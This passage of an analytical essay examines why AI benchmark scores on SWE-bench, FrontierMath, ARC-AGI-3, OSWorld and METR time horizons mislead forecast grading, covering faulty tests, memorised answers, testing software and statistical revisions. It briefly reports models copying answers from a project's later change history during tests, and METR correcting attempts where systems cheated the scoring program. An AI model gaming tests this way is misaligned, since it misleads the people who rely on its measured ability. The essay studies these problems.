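| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

One task from Pylint, a program that checks Python code, illustrates the most common fault. The description asks for diagrams that show the types of variables, but the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description. A model that solves the problem with a function of any other name will fail the tests. In a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the original programmer had fixed three problems. The description covers only one, but the tests check all three. OpenAI often saw models fix the described problem and still fail the tests.

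The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%, and neither the survey's forecast of 88% nor AI 2027's forecast of 85% could have come true.

But the audit doesn't establish a ceiling, because OpenAI described the faulty tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", and a model can still pass a task that is only extremely difficult. If a test requires a function called `get_annotation`, for example, a correct fix will pass when the model happens to choose that name. Epoch's figure of 87% is above 83.6%, so some model must already have passed a few of the faulty tasks.

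The total of 82 could also be too low. OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 found difficult, so its method could not reveal tests that are too lenient. A model that passes such a test with an incomplete fix appears to have solved the task, which makes its score too high. Because of how OpenAI selected the tasks, the rate of 59.4% also cannot be applied to the other 362, most of which are probably sound.

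### Were the forecasters wrong?

The survey asked for a score, and all three forecasts of it were too high. But most people who read such forecasts want to know how good AI has become at programming, and because of the faulty tests, the forecasts could have been too low as estimates of that ability.

The survey's median missed by 7.1 points, or about 36 tasks. If the tests rejected correct fixes from the best model of 2025 on 36 of the 82 faulty tasks, the model could really do 88% of the tasks, and the forecast was right. AI 2027 missed by 10.5 points, or about 53 tasks, so the same explanation would require the tests to have rejected correct fixes on nearly two-thirds of the faulty tasks, which is possible but much less likely. OpenAI's engineers judged whether the tasks were fair but did not count how many rejected fixes were correct, which a grader would need to know.

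Another approach is to drop the faulty tasks and calculate a score on the remaining 418. A model that scores 80.9% on the full set passes 404 or 405 tasks. If none of those were faulty, its score on the sound tasks would be 97%. If 31 were faulty, it would be 89%. The figure of 31 comes from OpenAI's finding that its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible.

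### Evidence of leaked answers

Those 31 successes made OpenAI suspect contamination, the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in a model's training data. SWE-bench Verified, the projects behind it and their release notes are all public and popular. In one task from Django, a toolkit for building websites, the tests require a setting named `edit_only` that the task description doesn't ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning text, generated before its answer, included a remark that such a setting might have appeared "around 4.1 or 4.2" (versions of Django). The setting did first appear in version 4.1.

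OpenAI then looked for contamination more systematically. It gave GPT-5 the description, tests and original fix for each task, and had it question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had 15 turns to draw out what each model had memorized, and could change its approach after each reply. Another model rated how much task-specific information each answer contained. For the strongest cases of contamination, OpenAI checked that GPT-5's questions had not given the answer away.

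All three models could reproduce parts of some tasks. GPT-5.2-Chat produced the original programmer's exact change from a short piece of the task description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identification number, produced details of the description and the fix, including the lines where the change belonged.

These examples show that some tasks are contaminated, but OpenAI did not say how many. Recall under persistent questioning may also overstate the effect on scores, because a model that can recite a fix when pressed may not use that memory in an ordinary test run, and it would have solved an easy task anyway.

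### Two errors in opposite directions

Let *p* be the share of tasks for which a model can work out a correct fix by itself. Let *r* be the share where the tests reject such a fix, and *m* the share that the model passes only because it remembers the answer or because the tests are too lenient. The score is then

*s* = *p* − *r* + *m*,

and its measurement error is *m* − *r*. For the best model of 2025, *s* was 80.9%. If *r* was 10% and *m* was 3%, the model's real ability was 87.9% and the survey's median was almost exactly right. If *r* was 5% and *m* was 10%, real ability was 75.9% and the median was 12 points too high. Both pairs of numbers fit the published evidence. The audit suggests that *r* was no more than about 16%, and there is no estimate of *m*.

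The two errors are also linked. Memorization helps most on tasks with unfair tests, because a model that has memorized the original fix can supply the function name that the description omits. OpenAI reported some evidence that models that had seen a task in training were more likely to pass tests that the description did not fully explain. More contamination therefore raises *m* and lowers *r*, so a correction worked out for the models of 2024 would not suit those of 2026.

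OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark. It argued that rising scores increasingly showed how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training.

### Scores above the supposed ceiling

Scores rose well above 84% within weeks of the audit. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had scored 80.8%. In April, Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, reports even higher scores. The table shows how many of the 82 tasks OpenAI found faulty each model must have passed, even if it solved all 418 others. Some counts include halves because Anthropic averages scores over several runs.

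| Model | Score | Tasks passed | Faulty tasks passed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 443 | 25 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 469.5 | 51.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95% | 475 | 57 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | 477.5 | 59.5 |

Mythos 5 passed almost three-quarters of the faulty tasks, so 84% was not the maximum possible score. Neither was 90%, which would have been the maximum if a tenth of the tasks, the upper end of Epoch's earlier estimate, had been impossible. Anthropic's card still describes the 500 tasks as "each verified by human engineers as solvable" and does not discuss the audit.

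A strong model could pass an unfair test honestly. It might guess a function's name from the surrounding code, or write a fix thorough enough to solve problems missing from the description. It would get the same score if it had simply remembered the answer.

Scores reached both forecasts less than a year late. The record was still 80.9% when OpenAI published its audit on February 23, 2026, but it was above 88% by April. The survey's median was therefore reached two to four months late, and AI 2027's 85% about eight to ten months late. If memorized answers produced part of the jump, the real delays were longer.

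### How testers detect contamination

Anthropic tested whether Mythos Preview scored highly because it had memorised the answers. A Claude model compared each submitted fix with the original fix and estimated the probability, from 0 to 1, that the submitted fix was memorised. Evidence included identical code that could naturally have been written other ways, and comments with the same distinctive wording. Similarities that any competent programmer would produce did not count. A simpler program checked for copied comments. If either method flagged an attempt by any of the models compared, Anthropic treated the task as suspect for all of them.

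It then recalculated the scores without the suspect tasks at every possible cut-off. At a cut-off of 0.7, which removed 8 to 15% of the tasks in each of three SWE-bench benchmarks, Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. Its lead on SWE-bench Verified had been 13.1 points, so most of it remained. Anthropic concluded that memorization was not the main reason for the improvement.

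There were still signs of memorisation. When Anthropic put the suspect tasks back in, the older models' scores fell and Mythos Preview's stayed about the same. Mythos Preview may have memorised some hard tasks that the older models couldn't solve. In one case it worked out and tested its own solution, then seemed to recall the original one.

The comparison is good evidence that Mythos Preview was better than Opus 4.6, but weaker evidence that Mythos Preview's true ability was near 93.9%. Neither method would detect a model that remembers the idea behind a fix but writes the code differently. The methods can also mistake a good guess for memory, because when a test requires a particular function name, every passing fix must share that name with the original.

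A developer can also search its own training data, which outsiders can't do. Anthropic did so for CharXiv Reasoning, a benchmark of questions about charts in scientific papers, and found most of the questions and their answers in the data. It then changed 100 of the questions, for example by asking for the second-lowest line in a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview and two competing models all did better on the changed questions than on the originals. Leaked answers had apparently not raised the scores much, so a developer can't tell how large the error is just from finding a benchmark in its training data.

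The simplest protection is to use questions newer than the model. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which took place after the company had collected almost all the training data. This works only for a while, because the next model's training data may include the same questions.

### The replacement: SWE-bench Pro

In February OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark made by Scale AI. Its tasks, 731 of which are public, require larger changes across several files. Using its questioning method, OpenAI had found fewer and milder cases of contamination there, and no model could reproduce a complete fix.

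Three months later, the company Datacurve compared the grading of SWE-bench Pro with that of DeepSWE, its own newer benchmark. VentureBeat (2026) reports that Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from each and had ten configurations of leading models attempt every task three times. A language model then judged whether each fix solved the problem. On SWE-bench Pro, the tests rejected 24% of the correct fixes and accepted 8.5% of the wrong ones. On DeepSWE, the rates were 1.1% and 0.3%.

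These rates allow a rough correction. If a model really solves a share *p* of the tasks, its expected score on SWE-bench Pro is

*s* = 0.76*p* + 0.085(1 − *p*).

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%, which corresponds to a true rate of 74%. At these error rates, a perfect model would score 76%. Mythos 5 scored 80.3%, which would correspond to solving 106% of the tasks, so the error rates can't be the same for every model. They are also imprecise, because one badly tested task among 30 can move a rate by up to three points, and the judge was a language model. Datacurve also had a commercial reason to find fault with a rival benchmark.

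OpenAI came to a similar view of SWE-bench Pro after its own audit, and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark on July 8, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* (2026). In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. An automatic filter first picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then ran the tests and read the code, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 of these tasks to be broken. Five software engineers also reviewed each task and found 249 to be broken. OpenAI's two reviews of the same tasks therefore differ by almost seven percentage points of the benchmark. The engineers considered lenient tests the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

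OpenAI published the audit as it released GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 64.6% on SWE-bench Pro, well behind Anthropic's best models. The timing is somewhat suspicious, but Datacurve had already found serious grading errors, and OpenAI was withdrawing its own advice. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had dropped the benchmark because some models had copied answers from the record of later changes that came with a project's code. This kind of leak happens during the test, so removing a benchmark from the training data would not prevent it. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI deletes the later part of that record and cuts off internet access.

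The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Because 30% of the tasks are broken, a forecaster who extrapolates that rise can't know how much of it came from models getting better at programming.

By September Anthropic had stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports 81.2% on SWE-bench Pro and 67.4% on DeepSWE. Anthropic read Fable 5.1's failures on DeepSWE and found that the hidden tests had rejected some valid fixes, including some that were more careful than the task required. It did not say how many, so its finding can't be compared directly with Datacurve's rate of 1.1%.

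## FrontierMath and ARC-AGI: scores that depend on who ran the test

Even if a benchmark's tests are fair and its answers are secret, two testers can get very different scores from the same model. A language model only turns input text into output text. The tester decides what text to give the model, what to do with its output and when to stop. These choices are called elicitation, and each can change the score.

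### What a tester has to choose

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small two-dimensional puzzle games, is a good example because many people have run the same models on it in different ways. Players aren't told the rules or the goal of a game and have to work out both by trying things. The score depends on how many actions the model needs for each level compared with a human baseline. A score of 100% means the model completed every level in no more actions than the human baseline.

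The tester first gives the model a prompt with its instructions. In ARC-AGI-3, the prompt doesn't explain how scoring works. A model told that every action counts might play more carefully.

Scores also depend on which tools a model can use, such as a web browser or a way to run code. ARC Prize, the foundation that makes ARC-AGI, allows neither by default. It is especially strict about web searches because they could leak its unpublished games.

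The software that connects the model to the game, often called a harness or scaffold, passes the model's actions to the game and returns the results. It also determines how much of the earlier text the model receives at each step. The model has no other memory of the game, so if the software deletes the model's notes, the model has to start again.

The budget limits how much the model can write before it acts. Testers usually control this through a setting called reasoning effort. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scores 38.6% at medium effort and 62.7% at maximum effort with the same software. A spending cap can also limit a run. ARC Prize's policy sets a cap of $10,000 per run, which, if enforced, would have stopped all of its Astra runs at medium effort and above before they finished. Those runs cost between $17,000 and $48,000.

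The number of attempts can affect the score even more. If a model solves a problem on 30% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in four is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. ARC Prize uses a single run, while other testers keep the best of several.

Finally, the tester picks the questions. Some of ARC-AGI-3's games are public. Others are "semi-private", meaning that ARC Prize doesn't publish them but has to send them to developers' servers during a test. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, although ARC Prize considers the public games harder.

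The table shows how much these choices changed GPT-5.6 Sol's score. The third row comes from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The last row comes from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues. Their software has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens, and use it to plan.

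| Setup | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize's official software | semi-private | 7.8% |
| ARC Prize's official software | public | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's software with two memory settings | public | 38.3% |
| Zeng and colleagues' software | public | 95.4% |

Some of the last gain comes from extra attempts. When the model scored below 80 on a game, Zeng and colleagues ran it again with more reasoning effort and kept the better result. Programmers can also practise on the public games and adjust their software to suit them.

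### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

FrontierMath consists of several hundred very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. OpenAI paid for its development and, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, commissioned the 300 core problems.

In December 2024, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, announced in a livestream that o3 had scored over 25% on FrontierMath, when every model available at the time scored below 2%. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* quotes him as saying this was "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model used a lot of computing power during the test. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and on April 18 Epoch AI published its own result of about 10% for the released model.

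The gap has three likely causes. First, the models were not quite the same. OpenAI described the released o3 as tuned for speed (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*), and ARC Prize, which had tested a pre-release version, also found that the public one was different. Second, OpenAI may have used a larger computing budget or better software. Third, the questions may have differed. Epoch AI used a set of 290 problems from February 2025, and thought that OpenAI might have used an earlier set of 180.

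If the larger set contained the smaller one, the change of questions accounts for at most 9.5 of the 15 points. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers. Even if o3 had failed all 110 added problems, it would have scored 45 out of 290, or 15.5%. The rest of the gap must come from the version, the budget, the software or chance.

Epoch AI's own results for o3 also vary. The highest is about 18.7%, almost nine points above the figure Epoch published in April.

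Epoch AI compared developers' reported scores on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, with its own runs and found that most agreed closely, so the gap doesn't show that developers usually exaggerate. The GPQA scores may agree because a model needs little software or memory to answer a single multiple-choice question, which leaves fewer ways for two testers to differ.

### A forecast that missed by 0.7 points

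When the AI Digest survey opened, the highest known score on FrontierMath was 2%. After OpenAI announced o3, the organisers raised this starting value to 24%. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40%, and the question resolved at 40.7%.

The overall median forecast was close to the outcome partly because it combined two groups that started from very different numbers. Epoch AI reports that the median before the o3 announcement was about 30% below the outcome, and the median afterward was about 10% above it. If OpenAI had announced o3 a few weeks later, more people would have started from 2%, and the survey would probably have missed by more.

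The starting value of 24% came from OpenAI, while the outcome of 40.7% came from Epoch, whose scores are often somewhat lower. This may explain why the later group forecast too high a score. If "10% above" is a relative difference, their median was about 45%, which is 21 points above 24%. Adding 21 points to Epoch's best score for o3 gives just under 40%, very close to the outcome. Epoch attributes the error to forecasters reacting a little too strongly to o3. But they may have judged the pace of progress correctly and started from a number that was too high for the test Epoch later ran.

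Measured from Epoch's April result of 10% instead, the rise over the year was 31 points, and the later group underestimated it. The same forecasts can look too high, about right or too low, depending on which run of o3 the grader starts from.

The agreement between 40% and 40.7% is therefore much weaker evidence than it seems. The two published results for o3 differ by 15 points. That is more than the error in the survey's median forecast for SWE-bench Verified (7.1 points) or OSWorld (12.6), and more than the typical error in the backtest by Pimpale and colleagues (9.5). With that much uncertainty in the outcome, the result can't show that a forecast of 40% was better than one of 35% or 45%.

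A score that depends on who ran the test can still count against forecasts that were far off. In May 2025, Epoch's analyst expected the year's best score to clearly exceed 50%, and thought in retrospect that even 75% would have been a reasonable forecast. A more generous test might have produced a score just above 50%, but a score of 75% would have required a gap between testers more than twice as large as the one for o3.

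### OSWorld and RE-Bench

Two other resolutions in the survey depended on choices that respondents could not have foreseen. Epoch AI corrected the OSWorld score from 66.3% to 72.6%, a difference of about 23 of the benchmark's 361 tasks. This correction doubled the forecast's error.

A larger problem is that OSWorld's makers keep changing it. Epoch AI notes that a July 2025 update altered most of the tasks, and that later edits changed the instructions of another 10%. About a tenth of the tasks also use live web data, so they can become easier or harder without anyone editing them. The survey's starting value of 24.5% dates from before the July update, so the organisers in effect graded the forecasters on a different set of tasks from the one they were making predictions about.

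Tools also matter on OSWorld, which is supposed to test whether a model can operate a computer as a person does. A model can do much of the test by typing commands instead of clicking. Epoch thinks few respondents knew this. Some gave low forecasts because they expected models to struggle with images of the screen.

Even a benchmark's name can mislead a grader. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a September 2026 announcement, reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. The survey's outcome was also 72.6%, but on a different benchmark, so the match doesn't mean that progress stopped for nine months.

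On RE-Bench, a score of 0 on a task matches the code the model starts with, and a score of 1 matches the result of human experts. The benchmark score is the average over seven tasks. The survey's outcome of 1.13 is Gemini 3 Pro's average on only five of them, so those five scores add up to 5.65. The model's average over all seven would have been 0.95 if it had scored 0.5 on each of the other two, and 1.24 if it had scored 1.5 on each. The median forecast of 1.1 could therefore have been too high or too low by about 0.15, even for this one model.

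The missing tasks could have moved the result in either direction, but testing more models could only have raised it, because the question was about the best score.

### Two official scores for one model

In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly on ARC-AGI-3 when it had completed much longer video games, including *Pokémon FireRed*. OpenAI found that ARC Prize's software deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each turn. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest messages.

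OpenAI then ran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning from earlier turns, and the other, called compaction, summarises old text instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize now distinguishes two setups. The Standard harness is a minimal interface, the same for every developer, that lets the model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own methods of managing memory. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes ARC Prize's results for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers Anthropic's competing model.

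| Model | Standard | Adapted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 79% | 97.7% |

The last figure comes from a table in ARC Prize's *Results* that doesn't name the setup. It is presumably the adapted one, because the standard score is 79%. If so, which company is ahead depends on the setup. GPT-6.2 Astra leads by about two points with the adapted software and trails by almost nine with the standard software. The setup also affects the measured pace of progress. From September to November, OpenAI's score rose by 7.6 points on the standard setup but by only 0.1 on the adapted one, where there was almost no room left to improve.

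The software affected the score more than the amount of reasoning did. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with reasoning effort set to "none". That is 34 points above its score at maximum effort with the standard software.

According to The Decoder, ARC Prize argues for a fixed setup on the grounds that comparisons are fair only if no developer gets special settings. When each company brings its own software, a difference between two scores may come from the software rather than the model. A fixed setup also helps forecasters measure trends. If it lowers every score by a similar amount, the error largely cancels out when they calculate the change from one model to the next.

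Using the same software to test every model can still handicap some more than others. OpenAI trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning, so software that deletes it may hurt them more than a competitor's models. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize tested OpenAI's model through an outdated type of interface that lacked features of Anthropic's interface.

OpenAI argues that its settings are closer to real use because ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool, use them. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but the argument is sound. A forecast of what AI will be able to do should not be judged wrong because the testing software erased the model's memory.

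The right score to use therefore depends on the forecast. The standard setup is better for testing a predicted growth rate, as long as the software stays the same throughout, while the adapted setup is better for testing whether AI reaches a predicted level of ability. Comparing 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol with 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra gives a jump of 92 points in two months, but much of it comes from the change of setup. The jump is 55 points when both models are tested with the official provider-neutral software.

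### Why the best known score is a lower bound

Let *s*(*h*) be a model's true average score with setup *h*, and let its capability *C* be the highest value of *s*(*h*) over all possible setups. Testers have tried only some of the setups. The best score they have found, *B*, therefore satisfies

*B* ≤ *C*.

For GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games, *B* rose from 13.3% to 38.3% and then to 95.4%. OpenAI did not retrain the model in between, so the model must have had the ability from the start.

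A low *B* sometimes reflects too little time for testing. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists a score of 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, a record when Anthropic released the model in July. ARC Prize had tested the model only at high reasoning effort because the testing window was too short to try the maximum.

Better software can also make up for a weaker model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an ARC-AGI-3 competition entry that ran a compressed version of an open Chinese model on a single graphics card without internet access. The model tested hypotheses about each game and saved the confirmed rules in files. It scored 75.6% on the competition's public leaderboard, above GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% on the standard setup. The comparison is approximate because the two results come from different sets of games and Frieder also retrained the model for some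 entries. Frieder attributes the result to a combination of many choices rather than any single one.

A score fails as a lower bound when it exceeds the model's real ability. Memorized answers and lenient tests can cause this, as may have happened on SWE-bench Verified. Luck can too, if a tester runs a model many times and reports only the best run.

If neither problem is serious, the bound is more reliable for showing that a forecast of capability was too low than that it was too high. A model has already beaten any forecast below *B*, but a forecast above *B* may look too high only because the testers haven't found the right setup yet. Suppose somebody had predicted that the best model of early July 2026 would score 30% on ARC-AGI-3's public games. The forecast would have looked 17 points too high against GPT-5.6 Sol's official result, but by the end of the month OpenAI's run of the same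 model had shown that it was eight points too low.

In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast was 20 points too low for Cybench and also too low for OSWorld. Better elicitation would have raised the scores and made these errors larger. On SWE-bench Verified, where the median forecast was too high, it might have shrunk the error or turned it into an underestimate. A backtest that uses weakly elicited scores is therefore biased against forecasting models that predict fast progress.

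This bias affects forecasts of capability. A question about the highest score published by December 31 is settled on that day, even if a better run follows in January. But a grader who wants to know what that year's models could do should run them again with later software. This works only while the developer still offers the same model. Outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's 25% run on FrontierMath, because the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was not the version it had tested in December 2024.

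## METR's time horizons: how past measurements were revised

METR's time horizon measures the ability of AI systems in human working time, which puts weak and strong systems on one scale. The measure has become very influential. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) notes that *The New York Times* compared METR's chart to Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip. A time horizon is the output of a statistical model, not a count of correct answers. METR introduced the measure in March 2025 and has since changed the tasks, the testing software and the statistics, which has altered the values for models it had already tested.

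### From test results to a time horizon

METR tests each AI system on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It has measured or estimated how long a skilled person needs to complete each task. The system usually makes six or eight attempts at each task, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it keeps its current values, reviewers then look for attempts in which the system cheated the scoring program and correct the marks.

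Systems nearly always succeed at tasks that take people a few seconds, and they fail more often as tasks get longer. METR describes this decline with an S-shaped curve:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task and *p* is the predicted chance that the system succeeds. METR fits *h* and *β* to each system's results. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives *p* = 1/2, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope *β* determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, *h* is about 12 hours and *β* about 0.6. The curve predicts success on 82% of attempts at one-hour tasks, 50% at 12-hour tasks and 30% at 48-hour tasks.

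A time horizon of 12 hours refers to how long tasks take people, and AI systems usually finish the same tasks several times faster. A system's chance of success on a particular 12-hour task can also be far from even. On tasks close to GPT-5's time horizon, METR found that the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR estimates *h* and *β* by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the observed successes and failures most probable. Because some tasks closely resemble each other, METR groups the tasks into about 80 families and weights each task by 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

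The confidence interval comes from bootstrapping. A computer draws task families at random from the real set, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks from those families, and the model's attempts at those tasks, in the same way. It fits the curve to this new sample and records the new *h*. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. For GPT-5, METR's first version gave 138 minutes, with an interval from 68 to 281 minutes.

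The interval shows how much the result might have differed if METR had chosen other tasks of the same kind. It doesn't cover errors in the human times or in the assumed shape of the curve, because every repetition uses the same times and the same shape.

Nguyen and Fithian define the time horizon relative to a population of tasks from which the tester draws a sample. Under this definition, GPT-5 has a separate true time horizon for each population of tasks. When METR replaces some of its tasks, it may therefore be measuring a slightly different quantity, as well as making a different error.

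### The revision of January 2026

METR made its first large revision on January 29, 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* calls the old version TH1 and the new one TH1.1. METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, which raised the total from 170 to 228. It also changed the definition, the human time or both for 53 of the tasks it kept, so only 102 tasks, fewer than half of the new set, were unchanged. METR mostly removed or edited tasks with confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or easy opportunities to cheat.

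METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models that had TH1 values. It left out some models because developers had withdrawn them, and others because they had been far behind the best models of their time. The table shows some of the changes, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | TH1 (minutes) | TH1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 (1.6 to 6.9) | −35% |
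| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 (1.6 to 7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 (32 to 106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) | +11% |

A forecast of 200 minutes for GPT-5's time horizon would have been 45% too high against METR's first estimate and 7% too low against the revised one. Both estimates' uncertainty intervals include 200 minutes, so neither ruled the forecast out. The revision equals about three months of progress at the growth rates METR reported.

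Most of the new values lie inside the old intervals, but the later GPT-4's new value of 3.6 minutes is below its old lower limit of 4.0. Even the changes that stayed inside the intervals are larger than they may seem, because the intervals describe the variation expected from an entirely new set of tasks, and TH1.1 kept most of the old ones.

The revision lowered the estimated time horizons of old models and raised those of new ones, so it also made progress look faster. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The implied growth rose from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold per year, or from 21-fold to 48-fold over two years.

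A grader who mixes the two sets of values can also get a misleading result. For example, a forecast that starts from the TH1 value of 8.5 minutes for the GPT-4 of November 2023 and doubles every 165 days gives about 124 minutes for GPT-5, which came out 640 days later. That is 10% below the TH1 value for GPT-5 and 42% below the TH1.1 value. The second miss is larger because it compares a forecast based on the old scale with an outcome on the new one. A grader who uses the revised outcome also needs to base the forecast on revised inputs, even though nobody had them when GPT-5 was released.

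METR also makes smaller revisions without a new version number. Its safety report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gave the model a time horizon of 162 minutes (2 hours 42 minutes), but the TH1 column of the January comparison lists 173 minutes, 7% more. A grader who copied "the TH1 value" on two different dates could have recorded two different numbers.

### New tasks, new software or chance

In the same revision, METR moved its tests from Vivaria, software it had built, to Inspect, an open-source system from the UK AI Security Institute. To measure the effect of the switch, METR ran five models on the old tasks with both systems.

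| Model, on the TH1 tasks | Vivaria (minutes) | Inspect (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | +5% |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | −7% |

Because each model had attempted the same tasks twice, METR could compare each model's success rates task by task, which removes the effect of differences in task difficulty. In this paired comparison, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria. The other three models showed no significant difference, although Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon had risen by a third. A change of that size can therefore come from rerunning the same model on the same tasks.

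For o3, METR also ran the new tasks with both Vivaria and Inspect, so the effects of the tasks and the software can be separated. With Vivaria, the new tasks raised o3's time horizon from 94 to 116 minutes, and moving to Inspect then raised it to 119. Changing the software first lowers the time horizon from 94 to 78 minutes, and the new tasks then raise it to 119. The software's effect depends on the order, but the new tasks account for most of the increase in both cases.

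For the revision as a whole, METR also concluded that changes to the tasks and random variation between runs mattered most and that the software played a small part. It had no strict rule for selecting new tasks and thinks the new ones probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones. It accepted "this slight change in the quantity being estimated" because it considered the new set better.

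The large drop for the two GPT-4 versions may have another cause. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data with a flexible curve instead of assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. If a model's success rate is nearly the same on 4-minute tasks as on 8-minute ones, a few changed results can shift the task length at which it crosses 50% by several minutes. The estimates for the later GPT-4 version, 8.5 minutes before the revision and 3.6 minutes after, are both in this flat region.

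The flat region also affects how to read the trend. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### The mistake corrected in March 2026

METR's next revision involved no new tests. Until March 3, 2026, its fitting program subtracted a penalty that grew with the square of *β* when searching for the most probable *h* and *β*. Statisticians use this technique, called regularization, to keep a model from fitting random quirks in the data, but METR had no good reason to push *β* towards zero, and it now treats the penalty as a mistake.

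A smaller *β* makes the curve flatter. A strong model succeeds at most tasks of every length in the set, so its curve falls to 50% only near the longest tasks. If the curve is too flat, it reaches 50% at a longer task length, which makes the time horizon too long. A weak model's curve reaches 50% among the short tasks, and flattening it makes the time horizon too short. Correcting the mistake lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less, according to a METR research note from later that month.

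The news site Aigazine reported that METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, the best model at the time, was about 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 to nearly 98 hours. METR later corrected the estimate to about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A forecast of 14 hours would have been about 3% too low if graded in February, but about 17% too high if graded against the corrected value in mid-March.

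### Other curves and other tasks

The note also fitted the data in other reasonable ways. One weakness of METR's curve is that it predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, which real systems occasionally fail. Maximum likelihood fitting penalizes such failures heavily. If the curve gives a 99.9% chance of success and the system fails, the logarithm of the likelihood falls by 6.9, ten times as much as for a failure on a task with even odds. A few failures on easy tasks can therefore flatten the whole curve, which lengthens a strong model's 50% time horizon.

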